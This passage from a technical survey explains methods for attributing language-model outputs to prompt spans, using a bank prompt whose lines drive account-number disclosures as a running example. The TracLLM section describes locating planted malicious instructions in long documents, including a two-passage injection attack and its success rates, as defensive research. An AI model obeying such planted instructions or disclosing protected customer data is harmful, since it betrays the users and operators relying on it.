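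Fitting the formula to every subset takes 2ⁿ runs, like the exact Shapley value, but in practice one fits it to a random sample of subsets, and every run helps to estimate every weight. With 1,020 replies for 16 sentences, as in the previous section, leave-one-out had 60 replies for each prompt, which gives a score a standard error of about 9 points when rates are near 50%. If one instead draws 1,020 random subsets of the sentences and samples one reply to each, about half of the replies come from prompts that contain any given sentence, and the standard error of its weight falls to about 3 points. However, the weight measures a different quantity from the leave-one-out score. U's average effect is 0.195, while the effect of deleting U from the prompt in use is zero, and sampling more replies would not remove that difference.

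### Why the scores disagree

| Score | U | R | G | Sum | Runs for n spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | n + 1 |
| Add-one-in | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.92 | n + 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.213 | 0.213 | −0.227 | 0.20 | 2ⁿ, or about M × n with M sampled orders |
| Linear surrogate | 0.195 | 0.195 | −0.245 | 0.145 | 2ⁿ, or a random sample of any size |

The scores disagree because a line's effect depends on which other lines are present. Adding U raises the rate by 0.50 when it is the only line, by 0.28 when G is there, and by nothing when R is there. If U, R and G each had the same effect in every case, all four rules would give identical scores.

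Covert and colleagues show that all four rules amount to fitting the same linear formula, with different prompts counting towards the fit. Leave-one-out uses only the full prompt and the versions missing one span, and add-one-in uses only the minimal prompt and the versions with one span. The ordinary surrogate counts every version equally. The Shapley value gives a version containing |S| of the n spans this weight, where C(n, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size:

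(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

The weight is infinite for the minimal prompt and the full prompt, so the formula has to match those two rates exactly. With three spans, the six versions in between all have the same weight. The exact match at both ends is therefore the only difference between the Shapley value and the ordinary surrogate in the bank example. The surrogate predicts rates of 0.28 for the minimal prompt and 0.425 for the full prompt, but the true rates are 0.10 and 0.30.

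The right score depends on the decision. A bank deciding whether to delete a single line from the prompt it already uses should look at leave-one-out, which measures the effect of that deletion. The leave-one-out score for G shows that deleting the guard would double the disclosure rate. Add-one-in is more relevant to someone building up a short prompt, who needs to know what a line does before the others are there. The Shapley value divides a known total among the spans. The surrogate gives a span's average effect across many versions of the prompt, so it is useful for finding spans in a long text that may be causing the behaviour.

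None of these scores directly identifies the best set of lines to delete, but comparing them can help. U and R each score zero when removed and 0.50 when added, which suggests that something else in the prompt can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues read such disagreements as signs that spans interact. In their test of a prompt meant to protect a client's social security number, a span labelled "Conflicts" was mildly protective by leave-one-out but harmful when added on its own. In the bank's case, the obvious next step is to delete U and R together and measure the result. Sixteen lines make 120 pairs, so finding groups that act together calls for methods designed for that purpose.

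### How ContextCite works

The current approach to fitting surrogates to prompts comes from ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024. They designed it for a model that answers a query using supplied text, such as a news article. The basic idea was already in LIME and in research that traces a model's predictions to its training examples. ContextCite applies it to generated text in six steps:

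1. Split the supplied text into sentences, and keep the query and the model's original response fixed.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences. Each sentence has an even chance of staying, independently of the others.
3. For each subset, delete the other sentences and compute the probability p of the original response by teacher forcing.
4. Convert each probability to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
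5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Use the weights as the attribution scores.

The method can also score a single statement within the response. In that case p is the probability of the statement given the prompt and the response up to that point. The same runs can be used to score every statement, so scoring the rest of a response after one sentence takes little extra compute.

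Step 4 uses the logit because a linear formula can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are possible for a logit but not for a probability. The change of scale also makes some effects more similar in size. In the bank example, adding G to the minimal prompt lowers the rate by 8 points, compared with 30 points when U or R is present. Much of that difference arises because the minimal prompt's rate is already near zero. In logits, the drops are 1.69 and 1.25.

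LASSO, in step 5, chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

up to a constant factor. The second term penalises the total size of the weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A sentence keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty. Ordinary least squares could not do this job with few runs. A text of 98 sentences has 98 weights and a base value to estimate, so 32 runs would leave infinitely many formulas that fit the data perfectly. LASSO picks one that uses few sentences.

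In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, a 98-sentence article on Antarctica's climate and asked about the weather there in January. Using 32 random subsets of the article, ContextCite gave its two largest weights, 58.1 and 33.9, to sentences about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and at McMurdo Station. The next largest was 3.06, for a sentence about how dry the continent is, and the section heading "Ice shelves" got −1.71. A weight of 58.1 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e⁵⁸·¹, or about 10²⁵. This factor is so large because the odds are for the exact wording of a long response, including several temperatures that the model was unlikely to guess.

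The McMurdo sentence caused part of the model's answer but doesn't support it. The article lists monthly average temperatures at McMurdo from −26°C in August to −3°C in January, but the answer gives that whole range as the temperature in January.

### Why so few runs can be enough

ContextCite relies on most sentences having little effect on any one statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on up to 1,000 texts from each of two collections. They deleted sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. When the model summarized news articles, which averaged 32 sentences, 95% of its statements had at most 11 relevant sentences. When it answered questions about Wikipedia articles, which averaged 103 sentences, 95% of its statements had at most 6.

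When only k of d sentences matter, a known result in statistics implies that the number of random subsets needed grows in proportion to k × log d. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only a few runs, while doubling the number of sentences that matter doubles the number of runs. Leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs on the Antarctica article, about three times as many as ContextCite used.

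Because the count of relevant sentences depends on leave-one-out, the real number of influential sentences may be higher than 6 or 11 in repetitive texts. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes little, so neither counts as relevant. By this test, the bank's prompt has one relevant line, G, whose removal doubles the rate from 0.30 to 0.60.

The finding also comes from articles, where most sentences are irrelevant to a given question. A system prompt may be different, because instructions about tone, length and format can affect every sentence of a reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they scored individual words. The surrogate was worse at predicting the effects of deletions, perhaps because a statement depends on many words or because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

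Random subsets are also very different from the prompt in use. A typical subset of the Antarctica article keeps about 49 of its 98 sentences, and few subsets keep more than 60. An article with half its sentences missing is still a usable source of facts, but nobody would deploy a system prompt with a random half of its instructions missing. In the bank example, U's weight of 0.195 includes its effect in prompts without G, which the bank doesn't intend to use. Keeping G in every subset excludes those prompts, and the weights of U and R then fall to 0.14 each, since U adds 0.28 without R and nothing with it.

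### When a linear formula fits

A linear formula fits when each span makes the same difference, on the chosen scale, whichever other spans are present. The Antarctica example comes close because its two main sentences supply different temperatures. Removing one leaves the other's contribution intact, and removing both has nearly the sum of their separate effects. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the measured logits, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent.

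No linear formula can represent two spans that do the same job. Adding U has a large effect when R is absent and none when R is present, but the formula gives U only one weight. Switching to logits does not help, because a change of zero is zero on any scale. The formula can only split the credit. U's weight would be 0.39 if R did not exist, but with R in the prompt, U and R each get half of that. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of split when they ran ContextCite with 128 subsets on documents that repeated a fact. The listed location of the fact got about a third of its normal score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single location did when there was no copy. A search limited to the top few spans could easily miss such a fact.

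Spans that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. If one line says "Follow the policy for verified callers" and another says "Treat every caller as verified", the model may disclose account numbers only when both are present. Deleting either line then stops the disclosures, so leave-one-out gives each line full credit, but adding either one alone has no effect. A linear formula again gives each line an intermediate weight, which matches neither the effect of deleting it nor the effect of adding it alone. Adding a term for each pair of spans would solve both problems, but it would require estimating many more weights.

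Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few random subsets out of the fit and comparing the surrogate's predictions with the measured results. This takes little extra compute and will expose a bad fit, but a surrogate can do well on this test and still be wrong about the edit someone has in mind. The bank's surrogate puts the eight prompts in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured rates. Yet it predicts that deleting U will lower the disclosure rate by 19.5 points, when the true change is zero, and that deleting U and R together will lower it by 39 points, when the true drop is 28. It is therefore worth running the deletion that a score seems to support before acting on it.

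A good fit also doesn't show where a statement came from. When *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well leave-one-out scores identify the source, they reached between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite with 64 subsets reached 0.51 on the one model tested. According to the paper, this is because a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so deleting the passage it used makes little difference.

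Earlier parts of the response can also hide a source's effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", using a text that states the year of birth. The age follows from the model's previous sentence, which teacher forcing keeps in place. Deleting the year of birth from the text may therefore leave the age just as likely, so the source sentence that gave the year would score close to zero for the age.

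## Estimating influence with fewer model runs

Testing 40 instructions by leave-one-out means running 41 prompts. At 30 sampled replies per prompt, that is 1,230 generations. Scoring a fixed response instead takes 41 passes, each much quicker than a generation.

Most shortcuts start from a fixed response, so they can't measure an apology rate directly, but they can narrow the list of instructions to test. If a shortcut reduces the 40 instructions to five candidates, the same 1,230 generations allow 205 replies to each of six prompts. The standard error of a difference between rates near 50% then falls from 13 points to 5. Narrowing the list only helps if the real cause is among the five.

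### Gradients and attention weights

The quickest estimates process the prompt and response only once. The gradient norm, for example, needs one forward and one backward pass. A program measures the size of the gradient at each token and adds up the sizes within each instruction. The method assumes that if slight changes to an instruction affect the response strongly, removing the instruction would too. It also ignores the direction of the effect, since a size is never negative, so a line that causes apologies and a line that prevents them can get the same score.

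Using attention weights to estimate influence doesn't even require the backward pass. A model contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier text. The usual score adds or averages the weights an instruction receives from all the heads, which treats them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that heads differ a great deal. They gave a small model a report of a football match and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The answer mentioned kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while two others gave high weights to words that seemed unrelated to the answer.

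Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h:

score(span) = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to the span), summed over all heads

AT2 learned the coefficients for a model from 2,000 examples. It removed 32 random subsets of the tokens from each example, recorded how the response's probability changed, and adjusted the coefficients until its scores predicted those changes as well as possible. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. In tests on question answering and summarization, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient norms. It was about as accurate as a ContextCite surrogate fitted separately to each response with many deletions.

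With 32 runs per response, ContextCite would need 64,000 passes for 2,000 responses, so AT2 suits a service that explains thousands of answers. Someone debugging a single prompt would do better to run the deletions, unless coefficients for that model already exist. It is also unclear how well AT2 works on system prompts, because its tests covered documents and the model's own reasoning. An attention head that is useful for locating copied numbers may be little help in estimating the effect of an instruction about tone.

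### Cheaper deletions

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the target and reduce the work in three ways.

The first way to reduce the computation is caching. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting the 30th of 40 instructions leaves the results for the first 29 unchanged, and a program can store and reuse them. Caching reduces the number of instructions that leave-one-out processes from 40 × 39 = 1,560 to 39 + 38 + … + 0 = 780. In practice the speedup was about 1.6 times rather than 2, and the scores stayed the same apart from rounding errors.

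Another way to reduce the number of runs is hierarchical search, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use. It scores whole paragraphs first, then the sentences within the highest-scoring ones. For 40 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, keeping the top two paragraphs takes ten runs on nearly the full text and eight on a text one-fifth as long. By the paper's formula, this is 3.75 times faster than plain leave-one-out. The method relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the correlation between a paragraph's effect and that sum was 0.97.

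The last way to reduce computation is to score the large model's response with a smaller model. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The smaller model can also be used to select which sentences the large model rescores. When the 8-billion-parameter model was used to select ten sentences, they included 85% of those with unusually high scores on the large model.

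Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. The resulting rankings were still closer to the exact ones than earlier methods' rankings were. With the 300-fold speedup, average precision fell by about 10%. This score measures how high a method ranks the sentences that people had marked as important.

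A small open model could also help a company whose closed model returns only text, because the open model can score that text. Accuracy fell somewhat, though, when Liu and colleagues used a small model from a different family. The method may also work less well for instructions than for facts. Both models can easily identify the sentence that contains a date, but the small one may not follow a formatting rule that the large one does.

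Hierarchical search can also miss duplicated causes. If the bank's lines U ("Resolve requests quickly") and R ("Customer satisfaction comes first") are in different paragraphs, deleting only one of the paragraphs changes nothing, and the search may discard both. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate text before scoring. That works for repeated passages but not for U and R, which are worded differently but have the same effect.

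### Searching a long context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long document for text that an attacker has planted, such as an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. To find five suspect passages among 200, it divides the document into eight groups of 25. It scores each group as a unit, for instance with sampled Shapley values, and keeps the top five. It then halves those groups, scores the ten halves, keeps the best five, and repeats until each group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, instead of 200 passage scores, and the text gets shorter as the search discards groups.

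One test used stories averaging about 18,000 words, each with a malicious instruction inserted at five random places. Each method then selected five passages. Precision is the share of the selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 11 |
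| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| Shapley value, 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others. Scoring each passage on its own, which ranks passages exactly as add-one-in does, was nearly as accurate as TracLLM and about 120 times faster. It did much worse when the attack needed two passages, one giving Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and another telling the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. In that test, it found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

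Wang and colleagues also change the scoring. For each group, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the changes the group makes when added, then takes the highest score from three attribution methods. In the bank example, keeping only the largest of each line's six changes would raise U's Shapley value from 0.213 to 0.50, and that of G, "Never reveal account numbers", from −0.227 to −0.08. This helps to find lines that cause a bad output, but it exaggerates how much deleting one would achieve. The search also discards low-scoring groups, so it would throw out G, which the bank may want to strengthen.

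These drawbacks matter little for planted text, because the fix is to delete the highest-scoring passages, and nobody has to write a replacement. In a version of the story test with three planted instructions, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, and removing TracLLM's top five passages cut this to 2%.

### An error bound that does not depend on prompt length

None of these shortcuts limits how far a leave-one-out estimate can be from the true value. Liaw and colleagues prove such a limit for a method that extends the gradient. They first allow a span to be partly deleted. Span i has a deletion weight wᵢ, where 0 keeps the span and 1 removes it, and φ(w) is the measurement at those weights, such as the log-probability of a fixed response. An attention head normally gives token j a share of its attention proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the token's attention score. If token j has deletion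 weight wⱼ, its share becomes proportional to

(1 − wⱼ) × exp(sⱼ)

and the head rescales all the shares to add up to 1.

Since the weights can vary continuously, φ has a Taylor series around the full prompt:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖwᵢwⱼwₖ + …

Deleting only span i means setting wᵢ to 1 and every other weight to 0, which leaves

φ(without i) = φ(0) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + cᵢᵢᵢ + …

One backward pass gives all the a terms exactly. A plain gradient estimate uses only these terms, so it can misjudge the effect of a full deletion. The later terms are harder to compute. A 1,000-token prompt has a million b coefficients and a billion c coefficients, although the formula needs only 1,000 of each.

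Random numbers make it possible to estimate the needed coefficients without computing the rest. In a simplified version for the b terms, each span j gets a random sign gⱼ, either +1 or −1. The program computes the sum of bᵢⱼgⱼ over all j, for every i at once, by measuring how the gradient changes in the direction g. Multiplying the result for span i by gᵢ gives

bᵢᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ, summed over all j other than i

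The products gᵢgⱼ are +1 and −1 equally often, so the unwanted terms average out over many draws. For example, if there are two spans, with b₁₁ = 0.5 and b₁₂ = 0.3, each draw gives 0.8 or 0.2, and the average is 0.5. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, so the method also works for the higher terms. They call the result of each draw a sketch. The program also estimates how noisy each span's result is and measures the noisiest spans exactly by deleting them outright.

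The guarantee depends on a condition called stability:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1

Here T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the coefficients of degree r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The function α sets the size of the limit and must not grow with the length of the prompt. The proof uses B = 4, so the limit falls by a factor of four with each degree, and the program can ignore all but the first few degrees. Because the limit applies to the coefficients of all spans together, the number of spans with large higher-order terms stays bounded however long the prompt is, and so does the number that need an actual deletion.

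Under this condition, the method estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability. The number of calls, counting each sketch or deletion as one, is at most of the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or the number of spans, if that is smaller. For an ε of 0.01 the expression is about 215, and for 0.001 it is about 2,600. The proof multiplies these figures by large constants. With its settings, an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure require more than 110,000 calls, so the guarantee saves nothing on a prompt with fewer spans than that. Such constants are often pessimistic, but for 40 instructions the 41 ordinary passes are still the obvious choice.

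Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For small ε and long enough prompts, no method that relies on the same kinds of measurement can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. Their proof considers functions with only b terms, whose coefficients are random. Each call reveals at most two weighted sums of the columns of b. After too few calls, at least half of the bᵢᵢ values are still partly random, and the worst estimate among so many is likely to miss by more than ε. This worst-case result does not rule out faster methods for prompts where few spans matter, a condition ContextCite relies on, or faster methods that examine the model's internal computation more freely.

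The experiment was much smaller than the problems the theorem is meant for. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what colour a heated coating turns, which only the seventh passage answers. They measured that passage by deletion, kept it in the prompt, and ran 128 trials of eight sketches each on the other eleven. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, as expected under stability, and the sketches were less noisy than those of an earlier method. But the test used one prompt and covered only the passages that hardly mattered. Liaw and colleagues note that measuring all twelve passages by deletion might have been faster.

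### What soft masking leaves out

At a deletion weight of 1, the mask has the same effect as removing the span while every other token keeps its original position number. It therefore misses any effect of the shift in position that real deletion causes. It also misses any change in how the tokenizer splits the text where the two remaining pieces meet.

The mask also can't test a rewording, because it only weakens text that is already there. φ has to change smoothly with the weights, so it can be a log-probability but not a count of apologies in 30 sampled replies. Even a perfect estimate would give U and R scores of zero, because their true leave-one-out effects are zero.

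### Influence that passes through generated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the prompt can affect the answer through those steps. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that she is buying two lamps at £30 each, and the prompt says orders over £50 ship free. The assistant writes "The total is £60" and then "Shipping is free." As with the man born in 1990, deleting the price and rescoring only the last sentence may show no effect, because "The total is £60" stays in place.

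*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method called CAGE that traces these indirect effects. It scores each generated sentence against the prompt and against all the earlier generated sentences, using any existing attribution method. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The lamp example might give these shares:

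| Sentence being explained | Price | Shipping rule | "The total is £60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is £60" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "Shipping is free" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

CAGE passes the share of "The total is £60" back to the text behind it. The price gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the shipping rule gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. For longer chains, the shares form a matrix A, and the total influence along all paths is

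A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. With deletion as the underlying method, 40 prompt spans and ten generated sentences would take about 50 scoring passes instead of 41.

The paper tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. It counted a necessary sentence as covered if that sentence received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage over direct scoring by an average of 40% and a maximum of 134%. With deletion scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so more than half of the necessary sentences still fell outside the range. This measure relies on the assumption that every necessary sentence deserves about the same credit. A separate test deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and tracked how fast the answer's probability fell. CAGE beat direct scoring in every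 comparison on the word problems, by an average of 16%.

Setting negative scores to zero is a serious limitation for prompt repair, because a safeguard such as G would score zero even when it prevents disclosures. The paper reports that keeping negative scores made the results much worse. Rescaling also attributes an answer entirely to the prompt, even when the model would have given the same answer from memory.

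CAGE explains only the reasoning that the model wrote. If the price were missing, the assistant might ask for it, or look up the order and reach the same answer another way. Sampling new replies to the edited prompt accounts for these possibilities, because the model writes new reasoning each time.

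## Finding spans that act together

In the bank's prompt, deleting U ("Resolve requests quickly") or R ("Customer satisfaction comes first") alone changes nothing, but deleting both cuts the disclosure rate from 0.30 to 0.02. A list that gives each line one score can't show this joint effect. One option is to measure how much a span's effect depends on which other spans are present. Another is to search for sets of spans instead of scoring spans individually.

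### Redundancy, conjunction and suppression

U and R are redundant because either line alone produces the behaviour. In a conjunction, the behaviour appears only when both spans are present, as with "Follow the policy for verified callers" and "Treat every caller as verified". In suppression, one span cancels another. For example, a shop's prompt might say "Open every reply with an apology" near the top and "Never apologise" near the bottom, and the assistant might follow the later line.

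Pure cases, where the behaviour occurs either always or never, show what each pattern does to the scores of two spans A and B:

| | Redundancy | Conjunction | Suppression (B cancels A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither, A only, B only, both | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Add-one-in scores of A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
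| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for redundancy and conjunction, although deleting A alone ends the behaviour under conjunction and does nothing under redundancy. In suppression, where B cancels A's effect, leave-one-out makes A look harmless, but A will start to cause apologies as soon as someone deletes B to tidy up the prompt. B also scores zero when tested on its own, because without A it has nothing to cancel.

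### Measuring an interaction

The pairwise interaction of spans i and j, given a set S of other spans, is

I(i, j | S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus its effect when j is absent. For U and R in the bank's prompt, it comes to

- without G: 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.50
- with G: 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.02 = −0.28

If the separate effects of U and R added up, the two lines together would raise the rate from 0.10 to 1.10, which is impossible. The actual rate is 0.60, which is 0.50 lower.

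An interaction of zero means the effects add up, and a pure conjunction has an interaction of +1. A negative value is ambiguous, because pure redundancy and pure suppression both give −1. The single-span scores are still needed to tell them apart, because redundant spans push the behaviour in the same direction, while a suppressor pushes against its partner. U and G ("Never reveal account numbers") have an interaction of −0.22 without R, and the negative sign comes from suppression.

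Because the value depends on S, researchers usually average it over the choices of S. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which extend the single-span scores of the same names, weight those choices differently. With three spans the two indices agree, and both give U and R an interaction of −0.39. The difference between −0.28 and −0.50 is the interaction of all three lines, +0.22.

Estimates of interactions between more lines have larger chance errors because they combine more measured rates. With 30 replies per prompt and rates near 50%, a simple difference between two rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A pairwise interaction combines four rates and has a standard error of about 18 points, while a three-way interaction combines eight and has a standard error of about 26 points.

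### Recovering a few large interactions

Testing every deletion of one or two lines from a 16-line prompt takes 137 versions, including the original, which is feasible. A 100-sentence prompt has about 75 million sets of five sentences, which is too many to test. Current methods assume that only a few sets have large interactions.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the need with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, which misses that the words form a double negative. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words or spans. A term has the same size in every version of the text and only changes sign, according to whether an odd or even number of its spans is missing. This is a Fourier transform for data made of on-off switches. SPEX then finds the large terms in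 three steps:

1. It runs the model on versions chosen so that the terms fall into a few hundred groups, and each group reveals only the sum of its terms. If few terms are large, many groups will contain just one of them.
2. To learn which spans a large term involves, it repeats the runs with some spans switched from present to missing or back. The term changes sign if an odd number of the switched spans belongs to its set. For a term with a single span among 1,000, ten such tests would identify it, one for each binary digit of the span's number. An error-correcting code, like those that repair damaged transmissions, extends the idea to larger sets and noisy outputs.
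3. It uses the terms already found to refine its estimates for the other groups, which can make further terms identifiable, and repeats until nothing changes.

SPEX copes with about 1,000 inputs, where earlier interaction methods managed about 20. But it needs tens of thousands of runs.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a set of spans has a large Fourier term, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a top-ranked set left another top-ranked set more than 80% of the time. All three pure patterns in the table have this property. A behaviour that occurs when exactly one of two lines is present would be an exception, but this is probably rare in prompts.

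ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets and fits boosted decision trees to the results. Each tree checks one condition after another, such as whether U is present and then whether R is present, so it can represent joint effects without anyone listing the pairs beforehand. The program then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 terms were enough to match the full trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues found that the trees' predictions on new subsets were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of LASSO, the linear method that ContextCite uses. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. For 100 sentences, the number of runs used in the experiments works out to between about 1,300 and 5,300.

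Butler and colleagues also used the fitted formula to search for the set of spans, of a given size, whose removal should change the output most. This search requires no further runs of the model. Removing the sets it found changed the real output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. For the bank, such a search should pick U and R as a pair.

Interactions read off a tree describe the tree, and the tree may be wrong about the model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add a correction. An interaction index of the model equals the same index of the tree plus the index of the tree's errors:

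φ(model) = φ(tree) + φ(model − tree)

Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the tree's part exactly. Spans that never appear on the same path from the top of the tree to a leaf have an interaction of zero, so the method can skip much of the work. It then estimates the remaining part from the runs it already has. This correction can add more error than it removes, because the upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of spans for pairs and to the square of that number for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 spans, and beyond pairs only for small problems. Most system prompts divided into instructions would have fewer than 30 spans. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX when there were few runs, and lower errors than the best regression method when there were many.

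### Interactions that change with the wording

An interaction measured on one version of a prompt may not hold after a trivial edit elsewhere in the prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions and made small changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". They treated the words of the question and the options as spans, measured the log-odds of the correct answer for every subset of spans, and compared the interactions before and after the change.

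In one case, the model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs, and changing the template switched its answer from correct to wrong. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across all the questions where the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and rough size. Most of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

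Interactions were more stable with instruction fine-tuning, larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and dense architectures, which activate the whole network for each token. All four mainly stabilised interactions among few words. Interactions among many words remained the least stable, perhaps partly because they are calculated from more outputs. A four-word interaction adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so small shifts in each can produce a large shift in the total. Qin and colleagues also counted an interaction as unstable if it more than doubled or halved, which a small interaction can do without much effect on the answer. They tested single words, and interactions between whole instructions could be more stable. Still, it seems unwise to assume that an interaction measured before an edit will hold after it.

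### Two kinds of smallest set

Someone who wants to stop a behaviour may not need the size of every interaction. A set of spans to delete would do. But "the smallest set responsible" can mean two things:

- A removal set is a set whose deletion ends the behaviour, with nothing in it to spare.
- A sufficient set is a set that reproduces the behaviour when the other spans are gone, again with nothing to spare.

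Suppose the bank counts a disclosure rate above 0.20 as the behaviour. Its prompt then has one removal set, U and R together, and two sufficient sets, U alone and R alone. In a conjunction, where the behaviour requires both lines, each line is a removal set by itself and the only sufficient set contains both.

If adding lines never stops the behaviour, a deletion can stop it only by removing at least one line from every sufficient set, because any set left whole would keep the behaviour going. Once the bank finds one sufficient set, it knows it must delete at least one line from that set, but it may have to delete lines from other sets too.

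### Searching for removal sets

The algorithm of Goethals and colleagues looks for removal sets, using a classifier to score the sampled outputs:

1. Score the full prompt, and stop if the result does not pass the threshold, because there is no behaviour to explain.
2. Mask each word or sentence in turn, sample again and record the new score.
3. Accept every single word or sentence whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
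4. Combine the rest into pairs, then larger sets, trying first those whose members had the lowest scores in step 2. Accept a set if masking it brings the score below the threshold, and skip any larger set that contains it.

In the experiments, the search ended after five explanations or 60 seconds. On the bank's prompt, it would test each of the three lines, accept none, and then try U and R as its first pair. It would therefore find the answer with five versions of the prompt. A longer prompt could need far more versions, since 16 lines have 120 pairs and 560 triples.

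Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small open models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

**Political leaning.** The models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. The study explained headlines that mostly led to right-leaning stories, with ten stories per version and a threshold of five. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model produced eight right-leaning stories out of ten. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to three, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced the count to zero, but masking "to" reduced it to one. Since "to" has no obvious political leaning, the gap left by the mask may be changing the story, whichever word it covers.

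The words did help predict how OLMo would respond to new headlines. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, then picked the 100 unused headlines with the most of these words. OLMo's stories for those headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the 49.8% to 31.4%. They did not test synonyms for other words in the same headlines, so some of the drop could come from rewording in general.

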